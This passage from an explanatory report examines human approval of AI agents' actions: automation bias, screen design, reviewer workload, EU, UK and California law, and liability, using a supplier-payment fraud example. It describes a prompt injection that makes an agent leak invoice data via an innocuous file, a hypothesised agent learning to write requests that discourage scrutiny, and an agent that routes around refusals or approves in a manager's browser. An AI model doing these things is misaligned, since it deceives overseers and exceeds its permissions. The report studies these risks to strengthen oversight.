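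Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. People who approve an agent's steps get fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge of the task. They come to rely on rough signs of quality, such as fluent writing, citations or code that passes its tests. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

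They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed requests. If a developer then trains the agent on those approvals as if they were signs of good work, the agent learns to write requests that discourage scrutiny. This is still a hypothesis, since they don't report measuring the loop in a deployed system.

They answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also say that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.
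- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but argue that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers one. No screen makes up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise.
- **Better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary.** They object that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Training on human preferences may not deliver them, because people tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers even when these make them less critical.

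The reply about adaptation has the weakest evidence. It relies on developers' own accounts of losing focus and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether people who have reviewed agents for a year catch fewer harmful requests than when they started. A company could find out by repeating a seeded test with the same reviewers, using new requests of similar difficulty. The reply about alignment also leaves out the more modest possibility that imperfect automatic reviewers take over most checks, as they already do in Claude Code and Codex.

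### What training can change

Training is the usual response to a failed test, but it has a poor record against automation bias. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 144 students use the same kind of fallible aid, some alone and some in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they must, and a third was also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. The training, the prompt and having a partner made no significant difference to how many events participants missed when the aid was silent. Across all groups, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

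Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature and similarly found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They judged that training or instructions could not prevent it.

The effect of rare targets is almost as hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised the number of false alarms. Practice can therefore shift a reviewer's threshold, which leads to more catches but also more false refusals.

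Training helps when the reviewer lacks knowledge. A new manager may not know that fraudsters impersonate suppliers, or that "python3 setup.py" can run anything. An hour of teaching can fix that. Regular practice without the agent, such as processing one batch of invoices by hand each month, should also slow the loss of skill.

It's also easier to teach managers a specific procedure, such as phoning the supplier about every new bank account, than a general scepticism of the agent, which they would have to sustain through hundreds of harmless requests. They can follow the procedure without suspecting anything, but only if the request shows that the account is new and the working day leaves time for the call. Training doesn't provide either of these.

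## Presenting requests so that a reviewer can judge them

A careful finance manager with plenty of time can still approve a fraudulent payment if the screen leaves out the fact that would reveal the fraud. Sometimes that fact is in something the agent did several steps earlier, rather than in the proposed action.

### A harmless step that completes a forbidden one

A November 2026 study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gives an example from accounting. An agent is checking suppliers' invoices against the accounts, and the user has told it that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

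A reviewer who checks this request finds nothing wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the agent put in the file and what the user said at the start. Tying the approval to the exact file wouldn't help, because the agent would send the same file that the reviewer approved.

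This is a cumulative violation, in the study's terms. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, in the request itself.

### Four approval screens

The study compared four screens by testing each on 20 volunteers from social media communities. Each of the 80 volunteers made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were harmful. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

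- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The exact-action screen added the details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log screen, but arranged them around the effect of the action.

For the invoice request, the consequence screen shows the user's restriction, quoted, at the top and the file's history next to the pending action below it. A statement above the decision buttons explains that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

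The log screen also records that the agent selected raw rows, but the reviewer has to find that entry and work out why it matters. The last two screens contain the same facts, so comparing them tests only the effect of how the facts are arranged.

| | Bare prompt | Exact action | Log | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
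| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Self-rated workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came with the added information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the bare prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points (10 requests out of 120) between the log and the consequence screen. After adjustment, the second drop was an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The interval includes zero, so arranging the facts may have made no difference to what people approved.

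The log screen introduced the user's instructions and the agent's history together, so the study can't show how much each helped. This matters for a company with a small budget, because its software can repeat the user's instructions in a line or two, but a reliable history of every file takes far more work to build.

Participants also refused more harmless requests as the screens became fuller, from 8.3% with the bare prompt to 14.2% with the consequence screen. The signal detection model from the previous section suggests that they judged better and did not just become more suspicious. For the study's totals, the model gives a *d′* (the measure of how easily reviewers tell harmful requests from harmless ones) of about 1.3 for the bare prompt and 1.8 for the consequence screen. If people with the consequence screen had refused only 8.3% of harmless requests, they would have caught about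 65% of the harmful ones, compared with 45% for the bare prompt. These estimates are rough because they treat all participants who used the same screen as one reviewer.

The catch rates themselves probably won't carry over to an accounts department, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

### Four rules for writing a request

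The consequence screen follows four design rules:

1. Restate the user's restriction in the user's own words, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient. These details should come from the software's own record instead of the agent's description, and the software should check again if anything changes after the review.
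3. State the combined consequence of the action and the earlier steps that matter to it.
4. Make each claim checkable, with a link to the events behind it. If evidence is missing, the screen should show that it is missing.

The third rule creates a risk that a reviewer will trust a wrong summary. The study didn't test how people respond to wrong summaries, but it tested the monitor, the software that tracks which files the agent made from which sources and finds the consequences to display. In 120 harmful test cases, the monitor raised an alert in 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" in 6. It did worse on cumulative violations, catching 69 of 80. When the researchers switched off the tracking of file origins, it caught only 48. A company with incomplete logs should therefore be wary of showing a confident statement above the "Approve" button.

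A single sentence may also be too short to explain a long chain of events. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log screen and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases, but doesn't test either.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on two AI agents, blocking reduced the number of runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The researchers suggest letting the software handle clear violations and sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

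### Displays that raise false confidence

A display can make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Each participant used two displays. One was the usual list of the agent's steps, with screenshots. The other added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

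Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the checklist and 271 seconds without it. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the checklist and 73% without it. When participants mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.64 without it. These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The uncertainty interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

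The green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The checklist showed one whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong. On a payment screen, "Bank details verified" with a green check mark could have the same effect. The screen should instead show who verified the details and how, or that nobody has.

Reviewers can also check a lot and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A finance manager could likewise spend ten minutes comparing the amount with the invoice and the invoice with the purchase order, and find that everything matches because the fraudster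 changed only the account number. A good request therefore names the check that would settle the matter, which here is calling the supplier on a previously known number.

### Explanations, forced judgment and changing warnings

An agent's explanation of why a payment makes sense may only give the manager more to read. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. By that standard, a link that opens the supplier's email next to the old contract is more useful than a well-written justification.

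Software can also make people think before they accept the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people online photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

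When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of answers followed its suggestion if it came with a plain explanation, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share of correct answers in those cases from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49%. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment supports interrupting people but doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. Participants also tended to give worse ratings to the designs under which they relied less on wrong suggestions.

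Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, but the difference was not significant. The group that saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But this AI scored 87% alone, so following it was usually a good idea, and we can learn little from the trial's overall scores about the cases in which it was wrong.

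Questions have helped less when people review plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before their final judgment, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The abstract presents the assumption questions as the most effective at reducing overreliance. They did significantly better than the what-if questions, but not significantly better than no questions. A further analysis, adjusting for differences between participants, linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions.

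A compulsory question before every approval is therefore hard to justify. For a few high-risk requests, the company could instead require an answer that also checks the request. For example, the manager could look up the supplier's account in the signed contract and type in the last four digits before the screen shows the account number in the agent's request. If the digits don't match, the manager will find the discrepancy even without suspecting anything beforehand.

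Changing a warning's appearance can also interrupt a habit. People in Böhme and Köpsell's experiment accepted familiar-looking dialogs more often, so a request to pay a new account should have a different layout from a request to pay a $90 courier bill. But the experiment showed different dialogs to different people and didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show how long a new design would keep a manager's attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, based on interviews and a survey rather than a test of such warnings.

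### Rewriting the supplier payment

A poor request for the $48,000 payment might look like this:

> **The accounts agent wants to use the payment tool.**
> Routine payment to a regular supplier. Bank details verified.
> Approve / Approve and don't ask again / Refuse

It omits the amount and the account number, and both of its claims come from the agent. The tool's name is the most prominent fact. The request also includes an option to grant standing permission before the reviewer has decided about one payment.

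A better version uses the same events:

| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
| --- | --- |
| Heading | Pay $48,000.00 to an account the company has never paid before |
| Clerk's instruction | "Pay this week's outstanding bills." |
| Company rule | Before the first payment to a new account, phone the supplier on a number from the original contract. |
| Exact action | Release payment 3107 to account 5520118734. The previous account was 2040556127. |
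| Consequence | The agent replaced the supplier's account number at 2:40 p.m. today because of an email. This payment would send $48,000 to the new account. |
| Evidence | Links to the email, the change of bank details, the invoice and the last payment to the old account |
| Missing evidence | The company has no record of a phone call to the supplier. |
| Reversibility | The manager can cancel until 5:00 p.m. After that, the company may not recover the money. |
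| Agent's reason, unverified | "Supplier has changed banks." |
| Choices | Approve / Hold until I have phoned / Refuse this payment / Refuse and restore the old bank details |

A manager who reads only the heading still learns the most important fact. The software takes the amounts and account numbers from the record the manager will sign. The agent's reason comes near the end, where it is less likely to influence how the manager reads the rest of the request. The phone number comes from the contract because a fraudster may have put a false one in the email.

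The line about reversibility follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts show whether and how someone can undo an action. The two kinds of refusal also come from that study. After one interviewee refused several requests from a programming agent, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. If the manager refuses only payment 3107, the agent might create payment 3108 to the same account. Restoring and locking the old bank details rules out the whole approach, provided the software enforces the lock.

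This version is longer than the poor one, so it suits only the short list of actions that really need a person.

### Giving reviewers time, knowledge and freedom to refuse

The better request also creates work, since the manager now has to phone the supplier. Whether that call happens depends on the manager's workload and position in the company. The evidence for measures in this area is uneven:

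| Measure | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| A limit on requests per hour | Expert advice and a simulation |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Expert advice |
| A pause before the decision | Experiments on AI advice, not on approvals |
| Subject knowledge | Experiments in tutoring and radiology |
| Freedom to refuse without penalty | Expert advice |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks but don't give a maximum number of requests per hour. A company can at least calculate an upper limit. Suppose each request takes 33 seconds to read, the median decision time with the consequence screen, and one in five also needs a ten-minute phone call. Requests then take 153 seconds on average, so a reviewer with no breaks or other work could handle about 23 an hour. The safe limit is lower, and placing seeded requests early and late in a shift can help the company find it. Requests beyond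 that limit should wait or go to another qualified reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. They also suggest dividing long-running or high-stakes work into shifts, and giving reviewers who miss a seeded request a break, a change of task or retraining. They base these proposals on research into fatigue and automation, and don't report a trial with approval requests. Rotation can hide a violation that builds up over several requests. If one manager approves new bank details in the morning and another sees the payment in the afternoon, neither sees the whole fraud unless the payment screen shows the earlier change.

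A short compulsory pause can help when people trust the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation, and their decisions improved. When trust was low, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation did not help. A pause may stop a manager from approving by reflex, but ten seconds isn't enough to reach a supplier, so the company also has to give the manager time to make the call.

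Subject knowledge offers moderate protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. The tutors followed wrong AI labels 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public. The very experienced radiologists mentioned earlier also resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, but still often followed them. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts tend to rely too much on AI just outside their specialism, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. A finance manager who is well placed to judge a supplier's new account may therefore be the wrong person to judge a script that edits the payments database.

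Reviewers also need to be able to refuse a request without suffering for it. Mitchell and colleagues advise companies to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, reward good oversight, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. In the accounts department, refusing should take no more clicks or written justification than approving. If a refusal delays a genuine payment, the late fee should come out of a central budget, not the manager's. If the clerk sends a refused payment to another manager, the new request should show the first manager's refusal and the reason.

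## What the law requires of a reviewer, and who answers for a bad approval

The Singapore framework and the six agencies' guidance are voluntary, but some laws set binding requirements for human reviewers. Most of these laws protect people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits. Much of the accounts agent's work, such as a $48,000 supplier payment that needs a finance manager's approval, therefore falls outside them, but the same company may well run another agent that they cover.

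### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has two articles on overseeing "high-risk" systems. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and Article 26 concerns the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

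- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. A company could have someone watch the agent and step in when necessary, if that works. Watching won't work for a payment that leaves the bank in a second, so an approval step is a natural way to comply when an action is irreversible. That is an interpretation of the text, not a rule in it.

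The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the nurses described earlier hardly ever checked a dose independently, even when the rules required a double-check. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, fields that probably include many of the likely users.

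Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers build the oversight tools and deployers supply the people. Neither can make up for the other's failures, such as a screen that hides the account number or a manager who has too little time to review.

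### When the duties start and which agents they cover

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

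Systems on the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors update agents often, so there will probably be disputes about which updates are significant.

Article 4 of the Act already covers the accounts agent because it applies to AI systems of every risk level. Since July it has required companies to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use these systems, but companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course might satisfy this duty even if the finance manager then fails to catch a fraud.

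Annex III, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, determines how the Act treats most agents:

| What the agent does | On the high-risk list? |
| --- | --- |
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No |
| Writes ordinary business software | No |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detects financial fraud | No, the credit-scoring entry excludes it |
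| Monitors and evaluates employees' performance | Yes |

The last row could affect a company that uses an AI system to evaluate its reviewers' catch rates and decision times. That system may be high-risk even though the payment agent isn't. Calculating the same figures in an ordinary spreadsheet wouldn't raise this issue.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the Commission's view, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a company can't lower an agent's risk class by adding a human approval step. The human's role can help show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption, but no exemption is available if the system profiles people.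 The Commission would also assess linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting recruitment among five agents.

If a vendor markets an agent as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the agent's purpose. The agent could then be high-risk even in a department that only uses it to pay invoices. A company that screens job applicants with an agent sold for accounting may also take on the provider's duties.

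### When a human's part is too slight to count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person explicitly consents to. The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee click "Approve" and arguing that a human made the decision.

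In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of its European counterparts as requiring reviewers to weigh up the system's recommendation and to have the authority and competence to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts that the ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. The ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

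The Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay loans and passed the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

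Under this judgment, Article 22 can still apply when a person takes the final step, if the software's output largely determines the outcome. The court didn't specify how often a reviewer must disagree or how long a review must take. Agreeing with the software most of the time doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, since the software may usually be right. But a company whose staff follow an agent's recommendation almost every time should be ready to show how they assessed each case. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so companies should check the current text.

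The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In most cases, companies may still make these decisions, but they must inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

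The critical question in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Reviewing a sample of rejection letters a week after sending them would fail that test. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance that will inform a statutory code. The government can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

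Companies may misjudge how much human involvement their decisions have. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers in an ICO study described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice.

The same UK Act sets a much lower standard for human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. These decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An "Approve" button gives an officer that opportunity, so a decision could fall outside the definition even if the officer always approves without reading anything.

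California's rules cover technology that uses personal information to replace, or substantially replace, humans in making significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. Under the test for human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

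| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU GDPR | UK | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must review | People the deployer assigns, and two of them for some biometric matches | Someone who genuinely assesses the case | Someone with meaningful involvement before the decision takes effect | Someone who analyses the output and other relevant information |
| With what knowledge | The system's abilities and limits, automation bias, and how to interpret the output | Competence to disagree, according to regulators | Competence to alter the decision, according to the ICO | How to interpret and use the output |
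| With what power | Override, reverse or stop | Go against the recommendation | Alter the decision | Make or change the decision |
| What proof the company keeps | System logs for at least six months | Enough to demonstrate compliance, in no fixed form | Enough to demonstrate compliance, in no fixed form | The definition itself requires no record of each review |
| If the review falls short | The company breaches the Act | The decision needs an exception to be lawful | Safeguards apply, with tighter limits for sensitive data | The company owes people notice and usually an opt-out |

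A human reviewer therefore has a different legal effect under the AI Act than under the other three laws. The AI Act requires a reviewer as an additional duty, and the system remains high-risk. Under the other three laws, genuine human review exempts a decision from the special rules on automated decisions. That gives companies an incentive to appoint a reviewer in name only, which is why regulators pay so much attention to whether the review is real.

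### What the evidence suggests about these rules

A reviewer can have every qualification these laws mention and still miss most harmful requests. Flawed recommendations misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had trained in evaluating AI output critically. Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but teaching people about it made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment.

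Formal authority doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. The Polish labour office clerks could overrule the computer but rarely did, reportedly in part because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. The "support" that Article 26 requires could cover both problems, but the Act doesn't define the word or limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour.

California's test comes closest to requiring an actual check, because the reviewer has to review and analyse the output. It would be hard to argue that someone who spends 1.2 seconds on each case, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did on average, meets that standard. But a reviewer who spends five minutes on the wrong evidence might meet it and still make the wrong decision.

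Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a "stop" button exists, but it takes an experiment to measure whether people press it at the right time.

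In practice, companies may offer much weaker evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The chart shows who has the job but not how well they do it, which seeded requests would show. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, so a regulator has some basis for asking for such results. The text doesn't require them, though the Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

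### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably. Governments can then cite human review to justify using a faulty or controversial algorithm, even though the reviewer fails to correct its faults. Such policies also shift responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the employees who work with it.

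The strength of this argument depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly refuse benefits to 100 people and a reviewer would catch 14 of the errors. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewer saves 14 people from a wrong refusal. If the agency could introduce the algorithm only because it promised human review, the promise leads to the 86 wrong refusals that the reviewer misses. A fair comparison must also count the mistakes that staff would make without any algorithm.

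*Better together* (2025), an article on fairness and the AI Act, reports claims in the literature that human oversight can reduce bias and error and can make identifiable people accountable. Accountability can be worth having even if reviewers catch few errors, because someone harmed by a decision needs somebody to appeal to.

Green still allows for human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would get to review that justification before the agency could go ahead. This addresses much of his criticism, because a reviewer who misses most errors would no longer count as a safeguard simply by being there.

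A small organisation would find it difficult to produce this evidence because it may have too few reviewers to measure a catch rate precisely. Vendors could help by testing their approval screens with many users and publishing the catch rates, but each customer would still have to check its own workload and staffing. Cost is a weak excuse for not testing at a government agency that decides thousands of benefit claims.

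At least on the Commission's reading, the AI Act already prevents one of the abuses that worry Green, because adding a person doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. His criticism applies more strongly to the data protection rules, which give a company more freedom if it can show that a human was involved.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the person nearest to an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong. Her 2019 paper discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

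In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. US accident investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators, and its failure to address their tendency to become complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

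Vasquez bore some blame, since the job was to watch the road. Elish's idea is a reason to check whether the person who takes the blame had the information, time and power to prevent the harm, and whether anyone who designed the system escaped scrutiny. It doesn't excuse every operator, and it isn't a legal defence.

If a company sent its finance manager 200 requests a day, left the account number off the screen, and logged a fraudulent payment as "approved by finance manager", the manager would be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. A cryptographic signature makes this worse in one respect, because it proves who approved the payment far more convincingly than it shows the conditions they were working under. Amazon's description of its cloud outage as user error raises a similar question about how far the engineer was responsible for having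 excessive access.

### Who answers for the $48,000

Suppose the finance manager approves the payment, the money goes to the fraudster, and the bank can't get it back. The legal outcome depends on the country and the contracts, but parts of the law are fairly clear.

The agent can't be held responsible, because it isn't a legal person. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Small-claims decisions like this don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is conventional.

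Regulatory duties fall mainly on organisations. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that the AI Act's penalties apply to "operators", which include deployers. An employee who reviews requests normally does so under the company's authority, so the company is the deployer. The UK Act likewise places its safeguards on the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the personal data. Neither Act would lead to a fine for the supplier payment itself, which is an ordinary fraud loss and not a high-risk use.

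**The company** usually bears the loss first. It may still owe the supplier $48,000, because paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt to someone else. If the fraudster used the supplier's hacked email account, the supplier may have to share the loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had sent about $736,000 to a fraudster who had got into the seller's email. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which side had been better placed to prevent the fraud. In such a case, a documented phone call to the supplier would strengthen the company's position, while a record showing that it skipped the call would count against it.

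**The finance manager** may face discipline or dismissal. The company can sometimes also recover the money from the manager. German courts limit what employees owe for ordinary carelessness at work. In Scotland, Peebles Media Group sued a former employee, Patricia Reilly, for about £108,000 after she paid fraudsters who had impersonated her managing director. The company lost in 2019. A manager who colluded with the fraudster, however, could face criminal charges.

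**The agent's vendor** is harder to hold liable. The company's claim depends mostly on its contract, which may cap the vendor's liability or exclude this kind of loss. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only natural persons can claim under them, so the company couldn't use them to recover its $48,000. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

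It is less clear how much responsibility an approval moves from the vendor to the user. Vendors often tell users to review what an agent does. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the person followed the instructions. A vendor could therefore argue that the manager's approval broke the causal link between the agent's error and the loss. The company could reply that people predictably miss harmful requests, and that a vendor who knows this shouldn't rely on an approval prompt as the main safeguard. That reply is stronger if the vendor designed a misleading approval screen, and weaker if the company switched off a check the vendor recommended.

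Whoever could most easily have prevented the loss should answer for most of it. The table applies that principle to five versions of the fraud. The principle is based on fairness, and a court might decide differently.

| What happened | Who has most to answer for | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The screen showed the new account, the manager had time to phone, and skipped the required call | The manager, within the company | The saved screen text and the phone log |
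| The screen left out the account number | Whoever designed or configured the screen | The saved screen text |
| The manager had 144 seconds per request and the call took ten minutes | The company | The number of requests and the staffing that day |
| The software paid a different account from the one the manager approved | Whoever built or ran the final check | The signed record and the bank's record |
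| An agent clicked "Approve" in the manager's open browser | Whoever allowed approval without a fresh authentication | The authentication record |

More than one row can apply to the same case. If the manager skipped the call because 200 requests were waiting, the company shares the blame, and more so if the manager had already complained about the workload. Managers who can't check requests properly should therefore say so in writing and refuse or hold the ones they can't judge. Before buying the agent, the company should negotiate with the vendor over who is liable if the approval software fails.
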